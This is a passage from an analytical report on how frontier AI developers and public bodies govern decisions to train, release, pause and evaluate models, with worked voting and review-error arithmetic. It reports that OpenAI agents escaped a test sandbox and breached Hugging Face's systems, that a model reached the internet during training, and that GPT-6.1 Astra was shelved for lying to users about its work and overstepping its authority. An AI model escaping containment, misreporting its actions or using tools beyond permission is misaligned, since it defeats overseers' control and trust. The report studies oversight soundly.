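Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and must disclose each redaction in the public version. At least 200 employees see the complete text. Before July, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see it, but Anthropic decided that some of the material was too sensitive to share that widely in a company growing so fast. Staff with regular clearance still receive a version with few redactions.

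Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model, so it makes some decisions before publishing its account of them. If it determines that a model already in internal use poses much greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or automated research than earlier models did, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable. These publications help outsiders judge the decision, but they come too late to affect it.

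Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers the review that models go through before internal deployment. It also includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude may catch mistakes, but its approval is weak evidence when the assessment is partly about whether people can trust Claude.

OpenAI makes its reports and decisions available to the board and, with some omissions, to its staff. The public mostly sees system cards and blog posts, which contain more about test results than about who argued for what.

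### Who can rewrite the frameworks

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The Trust cannot veto a change, but it elects most of the directors who vote on it. Anthropic brought five versions of the policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight and others weakened it. In April the company gave the Trust its powers over outside review, and in July it cut the number of employees who see everything. It must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes.

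OpenAI's advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the leadership then decides, as it does on releases. If the framework would require holding a model back, the leadership can therefore change the framework instead, unless the board intervenes. In April 2025 the company reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. It also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, and experts disagreed about whether this was wise, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

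The next revision followed a breach in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said on 18 August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The new monitoring added about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs. OpenAI later said the incident had shown why it should not rely solely on sandboxing, which means running a model in a closed environment from which it should not be able to reach anything else.

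On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives early guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training of a frontier model. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and said that it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. OpenAI was therefore following some of its new procedure before formally adopting it as a written rule, and outsiders had no final text against which to check the company's conduct.

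OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* allows the two documents to define catastrophic risk differently. The company may therefore be able to change its voluntary rules without changing what it has told regulators.

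| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | 3.4, July 2026 | September 2025 |
| Who measures | Mostly its own staff | Mostly its own staff | Mostly its own staff |
| Who declares a threshold crossed | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, when they approve a Risk Report | The company; no single office known |
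| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a person he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust too if marginal risk plays a major role | A corporate governance body |
| Who can overrule | Board | Board, through its power over the chief executive | Alphabet's management |
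| What is on record | Internal reports; public system cards | Risk Reports and system cards | Model cards and safety reports |
| Who rewrites the framework | Leadership, after the advisory group's review | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | Google |

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's most disputed policy change was dropping its commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on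 24 February, dropped this commitment. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it expects to achieve by itself from those it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while less careful ones continued, the others would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic also found its earlier lists of required controls too rigid for future models that nobody understood yet.

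Two commitments to delay remain. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model over the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk. It must then match their precautions before it continues.

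Both commitments depend on evidence about rivals, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. If several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive, neither commitment applies. This is also when pausing would set a company back most and competition would be most dangerous.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticism of the company by listing costly choices it had made, including a delay in releasing Mythos. The list is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a delay threatened its position among the leading developers, which the earlier commitments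 covered.

The timing of the change also invites suspicion. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The difficulty of measuring a threshold is a real reason to redesign a policy, but it is also convenient for a developer to do so just before the policy's requirements become burdensome.

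The old pledge not to proceed without adequate safeguards was weaker than it sounded, however, because Anthropic could redefine what counted as adequate. In May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied that level to a model for the first time. Still, an employee who thought the safeguards were inadequate could cite a plain commitment in the old policy. Under the new one, she would usually have to dispute the company's overall judgement of risks and benefits.

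### The designation and release of GPT-6 Astra

In August, OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. After several more weeks of tests, it confirmed on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. The company said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical.

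OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It began releasing a more restricted version on 3 September. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was also less likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

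The designation is fairly credible because it was inconvenient for OpenAI. It drew attention to a danger in the company's main product and obliged the company to add safeguards, some of which OpenAI expected to block legitimate work by mistake. Readers have less reason to trust the judgement that those safeguards were sufficient, because it allowed the release to go ahead.

The April 2025 framework is little help in checking that second judgement. At the Critical level, it required OpenAI to have adequate safeguards during development as well as at release. But it did not define a Critical standard for those safeguards, and OpenAI was supposed to halt further development until it had specified one. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's leaders may well have settled on a demanding standard for Astra, but an outsider could not have looked it up beforehand.

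OpenAI announced the decision in the company's name. Under the framework, the advisory group should have assessed the threshold and the safeguards, and Sam Altman or someone he designated should have made the final decision. It is not publicly known how the group's members judged the evidence, whether any disagreed, or how closely the board's safety and security committee examined the release.

Anthropic might have handled the same model differently. Its current Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyber attacks. Anthropic could still have restricted the model without such a threshold.

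### The August and September pauses

OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It based these decisions on the Hugging Face incident and Astra's growing cyber abilities. OpenAI later ran the recorded activity from that incident through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but detecting a new attack would be harder because engineers wouldn't already know how it unfolds.

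In September, a model got online during a training run through a faulty setting in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and queried a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models.

Both pauses were more cautious than the published framework clearly required. The framework tied a halt in development to a model reaching the Critical level, whereas the September pause followed an escape that caused no reported damage. An executive can act quickly if she can stop training without first proving that a model has crossed a threshold, but she can also restart training without proof.

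Employees on call handled the first alert in September, but it is not publicly known who ordered the wider pause or whether the advisory group recommended it. The conditions for restarting are also vague. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, so the company itself decides when that condition is met. Under the guidelines of 28 September, staff would have to write down their reasons before continuing such a run, and someone could at least review them later.

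### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Also on 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to a model that was less than a month old. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the new model was more deceptive, in that it was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. Jain said it also exceeded its authority more often, by pushing ahead without asking permission and sometimes using external tools when that might be unsafe.

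Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing, so the process worked at least to the extent that their findings reached someone who could stop the release. OpenAI still hoped to train the same base model further and use it in later versions of GPT-6. The company also said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models affected by the September pause.

Jain gave the reasons for the decision and Altman defended it on television, but neither is publicly known to have made it alone. It is also not known how much worse the model performed, or whether any result would have automatically blocked its release. Altman described it as a normal business decision, since users would not have liked the model. In November, OpenAI presented the decision as an example of holding back a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

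Both explanations can be true, because a model that lies about its work is both dangerous and a bad product. The case is therefore a weak test of OpenAI's safety procedure. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and paid for, but that posed a danger they would never notice. Astra was closer to such a model, and OpenAI released it with restrictions.

### Anthropic's delay in November

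Anthropic had decided on a pause of its own by late October, before its stock market listing. On 30 November, after the listing, Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

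Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He did not present the delay as required by the Responsible Scaling Policy. Since April, Anthropic had stated explicitly in that policy that it could pause even when neither of its commitments to delay applied. Its leaders used that freedom here, which is some evidence for their claim that dropping the pledge did not mean giving up on pauses.

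Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides which research counts as safety work, and that outsiders never saw the original date for the pretraining run and won't see the day it starts. According to the essay, one reason to believe Anthropic is that it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

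## How separate votes and judgements become one decision

Several people usually take part in a decision to train, release or pause a model, and they may disagree. The outcome can then depend on the rule for combining their views. At Larkfield, raising the threshold from three votes to four stopped a release. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have studied such rules for decades, mostly with simple arithmetic.

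### Voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to her influence. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, made this point in 1965 about the board that governed Nassau County, New York. Its six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a proposal needed 58 of the 115 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass it together. The member with 21 votes could never change a result, because even if a member with 31 votes and both of the smallest members joined her, they had only 56.

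The Banzhaf index measures how often each voter could change the result. The calculation covers every combination of voters who might support a proposal. A voter has a "swing" in a combination if the proposal passes with her vote and fails without it. Her index is her number of swings divided by the total for all voters.

Suppose three members of Larkfield's five-seat committee always vote together. A proposal needs three votes, so the three decide alone. The bloc has all the swings and an index of 100%. The other two members have 40% of the votes and an index of zero.

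On a seven-seat board that needs four votes to pass a proposal, a bloc of three directors can't pass anything alone. It has a swing, meaning its votes decide the outcome, whenever one, two or three of the other four directors support the proposal, which can happen in 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 ways. Each of the other four has only two swings, one when the bloc is in favour and the remaining three directors are against, and one when those positions are reversed. That makes 14 + (4 × 2) = 22 swings in total, so the bloc has 64% of the voting power with 43% of the seats, while each other director has 9% with 14% of the seats.

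If the board raises the threshold to five votes, the bloc's index falls to 48% (11 of 23 swings), but the bloc gains a veto because the other four directors can no longer pass anything without it. A single index does not distinguish the power to pass a proposal from the power to block one. The higher threshold gives a bloc that wants to release models less power, since it needs two allies instead of one, but gives a bloc that opposes a new safety rule more, since it can now block the rule alone.

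At Anthropic, the four directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust would decide any majority vote on a full board of seven if they voted together. The trustees who elect them also need a voting rule. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* reported in October 2026 that Stubbs had filled one of two vacancies, which suggests that four of the five trustees' seats were then occupied. Four trustees can split two to two over a candidate, and any rule for breaking that tie would presumably have been in the unpublished trust agreement.

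The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each voter tossed a coin. Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi objected in 2004 that real elections do not fit this assumption. The assumption probably fits boards even worse, because directors read the same papers and often vote unanimously. The index is better read as a description of what the rules make possible than as a forecast. Its result also depends on who votes together, which is not written in a charter.

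### How many reviewers it should take to stop a release

Voting power matters most when people want different things. Reviewers who all want to release safe models and hold back dangerous ones still need a rule for combining their judgements, because each of them sometimes makes mistakes.

In 1986, the economists Raj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of approving projects. In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. Any one reviewer can stop a model release in a hierarchy, whereas a polyarchy stops it only if every reviewer rejects it.

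Suppose again that three reviewers work independently, and that each misses a real hazard 20% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe model 10% of the time. If any one of them can stop the release, a hazard gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. But a safe model is stopped whenever at least one of them raises a false alarm, which happens 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 27.1% of the time.

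If stopping the release takes a majority, a hazard gets through when at least two reviewers miss it. The chance is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 for exactly two misses plus 0.2³ for three, or 10.4% in total. False alarms fall to 2.8%. If all three must agree to stop the release, a single miss lets the hazard through, which happens 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of the time, but false alarms fall to 0.1%. Depending on how the company counts their votes, the same three reviewers therefore miss anywhere from 0.8% of hazards, when any one of them can stop the release, to 48.8%, when all three must agree.

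The best rule depends on how common hazards are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 100 of 1,000 models are hazardous, letting any one reviewer stop a release, instead of requiring a majority, prevents about 10 more hazardous releases but holds back about 219 more safe models. That is worthwhile only if a hazardous release does more than about 23 times as much harm as wrongly holding back a safe model. If only 10 of the 1,000 models are hazardous, the threshold rises to about 250 times. Releasing a model that might help someone make a biological weapon may do more than 250 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, while releasing a model that is occasionally rude to customers probably does less than 23 times as much.

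#### Reviewers who share evidence

All of these figures assume that one reviewer's mistake does not make another's more likely. That assumption fails when reviewers read the same test results, because if the tests miss a dangerous ability, everyone who relies on them is likely to miss it too.

In this example, each reviewer's error rates stay the same, but about half of the errors come from the shared tests. In 10% of hazardous cases, the tests don't reveal the hazard and all three reviewers miss it. In the other 90%, each reviewer independently misses it one time in nine. Each still misses 20% overall, because 0.1 + (0.9 × 1/9) = 0.2. For 5% of safe models, misleading test results cause all three reviewers to raise a false alarm, and separate mistakes account for the rest of each reviewer's 10% false-alarm rate.

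| Rule for stopping a release | Missed hazards, independent reviewers | False alarms, independent reviewers | Missed hazards, shared tests | False alarms, shared tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can stop it | 0.8% | 27.1% | 10.1% | 19.2% |
| Two of the three must agree | 10.4% | 2.8% | 13.1% | 5.8% |
| All three must agree | 48.8% | 0.1% | 36.8% | 5.0% |

The most cautious rule now misses about one hazard in ten instead of one in 125. Adding reviewers would not bring the figure below 10%, because the tests themselves fail that often. If a company sends one staff report to an advisory group, the chief executive and a board committee, all three reviews may repeat the same mistake. An outside evaluator who runs different tests may add more protection than several more people reading the original report.

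#### Reviewers who anticipate each other

The rule can also change how reviewers behave. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed this for juries in 1998. Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote affects the verdict only when everyone else has voted to convict, and their votes are evidence of guilt. A juror who cares about the verdict should take this into account, and may therefore vote to convict despite her own doubts.

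The same reasoning could weaken a rule under which any reviewer can stop a release. Suppose again that one model in ten is hazardous. If a reviewer with the error rates above finds a problem, the chance of a real hazard is 47% based on her evidence alone. But her objection changes the outcome only if the other two independent reviewers found nothing. In that case the chance is only about 4%, so she may decide that she is probably wrong and keep quiet. If all three reason this way, the rule catches fewer hazards than the table indicates. A company can reduce the problem by asking each reviewer to record what she found before anybody votes, so that she reports her evidence without guessing what the others saw.

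### When a majority contradicts itself

Reviewers often have to judge the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. Suppose all three reviewers agree that Larkfield should release a model if and only if its tests are reliable and its safeguards suffice, but disagree about whether these conditions are met.

| | The tests are reliable | The safeguards suffice | Release the model |
|---|---|---|---|
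| First reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | No |
| Third reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for release and rejects the release. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had described the same pattern in courts with several judges, where a majority can accept every element of a claim while a different majority finds against the claimant.

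Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. They considered rules that meet three conditions. The rule must work for any consistent set of views the members might hold, give all members equal weight, and decide every proposition in the same way, based only on the members' views on that proposition. When the propositions are logically connected, as they are here, no rule that meets all three can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

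A committee therefore has to give up one of the conditions, and most give up the third. They can either vote only on the reasons and let the conclusion follow, in which case Larkfield releases the model, or vote only on the conclusion, in which case it doesn't. A chair who knows what her colleagues think can get either result without anyone changing a vote, by choosing which question they vote on.

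Voting on the conclusion is the more cautious method in this kind of case. Suppose each reviewer independently judges each reason correctly 80% of the time. If the safeguards suffice but the tests are unreliable, the committee wrongly releases the model 9.3% of the time when it votes on the reasons and 6.9% when it votes on the conclusion. But when both conditions hold, it releases the model 80% of the time if it votes on the reasons and only 70% if it votes on the conclusion.

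The dilemma can also cause a truthful report to mislead outsiders. Larkfield could announce that most reviewers found the tests reliable and most found the safeguards sufficient. Readers would assume that most reviewers favoured release, when two of the three opposed it. To prevent this, the company would have to publish the vote on release or each reviewer's full set of judgements.

### The Frontier Model Forum

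Shared evaluation bodies face the same problems, and they differ greatly in how much of their voting procedure is public. Representatives of the Frontier Model Forum's member companies sit on an operating board that oversees the executive director, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

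The Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, as reproduced on the website Siviq, describes one class of voting members, each of which may appoint one director, and indicates that the board's decisions do not need anyone else's approval. The return counts five voting members of the board but lists only four company representatives still in office. The fifth was probably the executive director, Chris Meserole. If he still has a vote alongside the six companies, the board has seven votes and cannot tie when everyone takes part; otherwise, the companies can split three to three.

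The Forum appears to have no public rule on its quorum, the majority it needs or how it breaks a tie. Such rules would affect the common terms it publishes. If six companies decided by simple majority, four could recommend a practice that the other two reject. If the decision had to be unanimous, the most reluctant company could limit what the rest could recommend. The Forum says that its 2025 brief on biological risks highlights an "emerging industry consensus" on a core safety threshold, and that another brief reflects preliminary thinking across its member firms about which test results to publish. Neither description shows whether any company disagreed, or how its objections changed the recommendations.

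Even a formal majority might not decide the outcome. The Forum depends on its members' fees, which brought in $2 million in its first financial year. A company that loses a vote can threaten to leave, so the others may look for a compromise even when they have enough votes to overrule it.

### The international network of state institutes

State institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI, the British institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom became the network's coordinator when the members renamed it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven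 forward*.

The network seems to work by consensus, but no definition of consensus or voting rule appears to be public. Consensus could mean that all ten members actively agree, or only that none objects strongly enough to stop publication. A one-member-one-vote rule would raise a difficulty because France is a member both in its own right and through the European Union. The coordinator's powers are also unclear, and whoever drafts a text and decides when discussion ends can have considerable influence without an extra vote.

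*International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, from the American standards agency NIST, describes one way of handling incomplete agreement. The network published a list of key practices for automated evaluations together with a list of open questions, so its members could publish what they agreed on without settling everything else. This format is less useful for finding out who disagrees with whom, since a question may be open either because the science is unsettled or because one government dislikes the answer.

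Other groups also take part in the discussions. At the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, members met with industry leaders and civil society organisations (AISI, 2026). Attending does not imply having a say in the network's conclusions, but no public rule distinguishes participants who have a say from those who only attend.

### The EU's scientific panel

The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act has the most detailed public rules. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission announced the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) specifies how they vote.

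The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a concrete Union-wide risk or meet the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members. On a panel of 60 that means 31 votes, however many members take part, so not replying has the same effect as voting against. If ten members do not reply, the alert needs 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62%, and if twenty do not, it needs 31 of 40, or 78%.

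A request for information from a developer is easier to start. The rapporteur, the expert in charge of a task, needs authorisation from at least one third of the members, or 20 of 60, so a minority can pursue a concern that most members do not yet share. The lower threshold makes sense because the panel may need the information to find out whether an alert is justified.

The AI Office decides what happens after either vote. It can refuse a request for information that it considers unnecessary or disproportionate, and it can close an alert without acting. It normally has two weeks to process an alert, starting when the alert is complete, and it can ask for more information before then. If it acts on the alert, the results can include demands for documents, an evaluation of the model, required changes and extra legal duties for the developer, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The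 Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

Action by this route thus requires two decisions, the panel's to raise an alert and the Office's to act on it. If the panel raised an alert about 80% of real hazards and the Office acted on 80% of those alerts, only 64% of real hazards would lead to action this way. These figures are again illustrative, and the Office can also act without an alert. Requiring the Office's decision reduces false alarms and keeps the power to compel companies with an accountable public authority. But it also means that the Office could take no action even after 60 experts voted unanimously for an alert.

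The panel's rules of procedure set some of its voting rules and must cover voting "including through silence procedure". Under a silence procedure, the chair or secretariat typically circulates a proposal, which passes unless someone objects by a deadline. An expert who doesn't answer therefore counts as agreeing, whereas in an ordinary vote for an alert, not answering works against it. This difference makes it important whether the panel can use a silence procedure for alerts, which the regulation does not explicitly settle.

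The panel adopts its rules of procedure by a simple majority of its members, but the secretariat must propose the rules and agree to them. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide the secretariat. The panel therefore cannot change its voting procedure without the consent of staff from the body it is supposed to alert. This gives the Commission influence over the panel's work before any expert votes, though it may be an ordinary administrative arrangement.

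The regulation requires the European Commission to publish the rules of procedure. The text of the Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, does not mention them, though they may be available elsewhere. The page reports a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, the difficulty of monitoring them and AI systems that improve themselves, but does not mention a vote or an alert.

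### Disagreement inside an evaluator

Evaluators also have to combine the judgements of their own staff. An automated test produces a score, but people must decide whether the test was hard enough, whether the model performed as well as it could and how much danger the score implies. Evaluators often publish their conclusions in the name of the whole organisation. METR, Irregular and the state institutes appear to have published no general rule on what happens when a team disagrees, who makes the final judgement or whether a dissenting member can publish her own view.

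The method of combining estimates can decide the conclusion. Five evaluators with a 10% limit for acceptable risk might put the chance that a model's safeguards will fail at 2%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 62%. Four of the five estimates are below the limit and the median is 5%, but the average is 16%. The group could honestly describe the risk as acceptable or unacceptable, and a reader who saw only the conclusion would not learn that one evaluator strongly disagreed.

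The team member who gave the highest of the five estimates may be wrong. She may also be the only one who tried a particular attack, in which case outvoting her would discard the team's best evidence. Publishing all five estimates, with the reasons for the highest, would let readers judge for themselves, as a dissenting opinion does in a court.

This openness has two drawbacks. A developer could quote the lowest estimate and ignore the others, and the evaluator's staff may be less willing to give an unusual opinion if the public can trace it to them. The evaluator could avoid most of the second problem by publishing the estimates without names, but if its team had only five people, the developer's staff would probably guess who had written 62%.

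## Who may act as an evaluator

Most places don't require AI evaluators to have a licence. Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it, though the developer may close their account if they break its terms of use. Testing an unreleased model, or studying how a company trained it, requires either the developer's invitation or a legal power. Developers mostly choose whom to invite as they see fit, but associations, governments and a few proposed or recent laws also have some influence.

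### Selection by the developer

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for its first phase of embedded evaluation: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside a model as it works. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers all four good picks but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

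Two months earlier, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will attack models to expose their flaws, assess their alignment and test their safeguards.

A developer has good reasons to want to choose its evaluators. An embedded evaluator sees trade secrets, and a careless one could leak them or give an attacker a way in. Few organisations have the skills, and the developer's own staff have to spend time helping the evaluators. But this power also lets a developer pass over a capable critic without giving a reason, and outsiders rarely find out when it does.

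An evaluator that has been given access usually wants it again, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that current standards for evaluators can do nothing about this incentive. The pressure is weaker on an evaluator that works with several developers. An evaluator with four client companies loses about a quarter of its work if it offends one, whereas an evaluator with only one client loses all of it.

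The developer usually also decides when to bring in the evaluator and what the evaluator does. A Frontier Model Forum report on outside assessment advises developers to engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. It distinguishes assessments that check how the developer did its own tests from those that apply independent methods. A developer that commissions only the first kind will get a second opinion on its reasoning but may never learn what its tests missed.

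The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September does not change who holds this power. The companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. NPR also described a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on in dealing with the companies.

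### The AI Evaluator Forum

Evaluators have formed an association, the AI Evaluator Forum, partly to agree on such rules. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members: Transluce, METR, the research organisation RAND, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at Princeton University, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, chairs the forum. Two of OpenAI's four assessors, METR and Transluce, are founding members.

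The Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. The reference list of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits the standard to Stosz and colleagues and dates its first version to December 2025. Under AEF-1, the company that provides the system must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, and it answers a checklist of questions about them, such as whether any of its staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor. The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

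On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, the Forum published an open letter. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for at least the following:

1. Evaluators are independent, control what they write, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes any reward depend on their findings.
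2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and encourages them to explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can disclose their methods, their findings and the terms of their work, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time and on narrow grounds.
4. The company does not retaliate against an evaluator for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, whether by suing it or by leaving it without money.
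5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The first condition is a boundary rule and would exclude some organisations. The other four mostly restrain the developer once an evaluator has been admitted. In Ostrom's terms, however, all five are norms, because the letter sets no penalty for breaking them. The signatories ask for such conditions to be codified and enforced.

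For now, the Forum cannot stop a developer from choosing an unsuitable evaluator. It can only make the choice embarrassing by giving journalists and critics a standard to judge it by. That influence depends on AEF-1 being widely used, but the three early adopters named in the letter (METR, Transluce and SecureBio) are all founding members of the Forum.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Evaluators have to work with the terms that members of the Frontier Model Forum write, including the advice on when to engage an evaluator. Joining the Forum does not make a company an evaluator, but a company that the Forum excludes has no vote on those terms.

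In September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page listed three criteria for joining. A company had to show that it had the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It also needed a record on safety, which meant publicly acknowledging the risks of frontier models, publishing guidelines for handling them, supporting outside evaluation, and having review processes that could delay or suspend a release. Finally, it had to take part in the Forum's work and commit to funding it for at least three years.

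For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so the capability criterion rises as the field advances. A company whose best model matches what its rivals released ten months ago can qualify, though it would be far behind the leaders. The Forum made the definition broader than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute.

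These rules cover entry, and the page set out no procedure for removing a member that falls behind technically or stops following its own safety guidelines. The three-year commitment to pay fees gives the other members a financial reason to keep such a company, and they may also prefer to keep it involved.

### Government institutes and their partners

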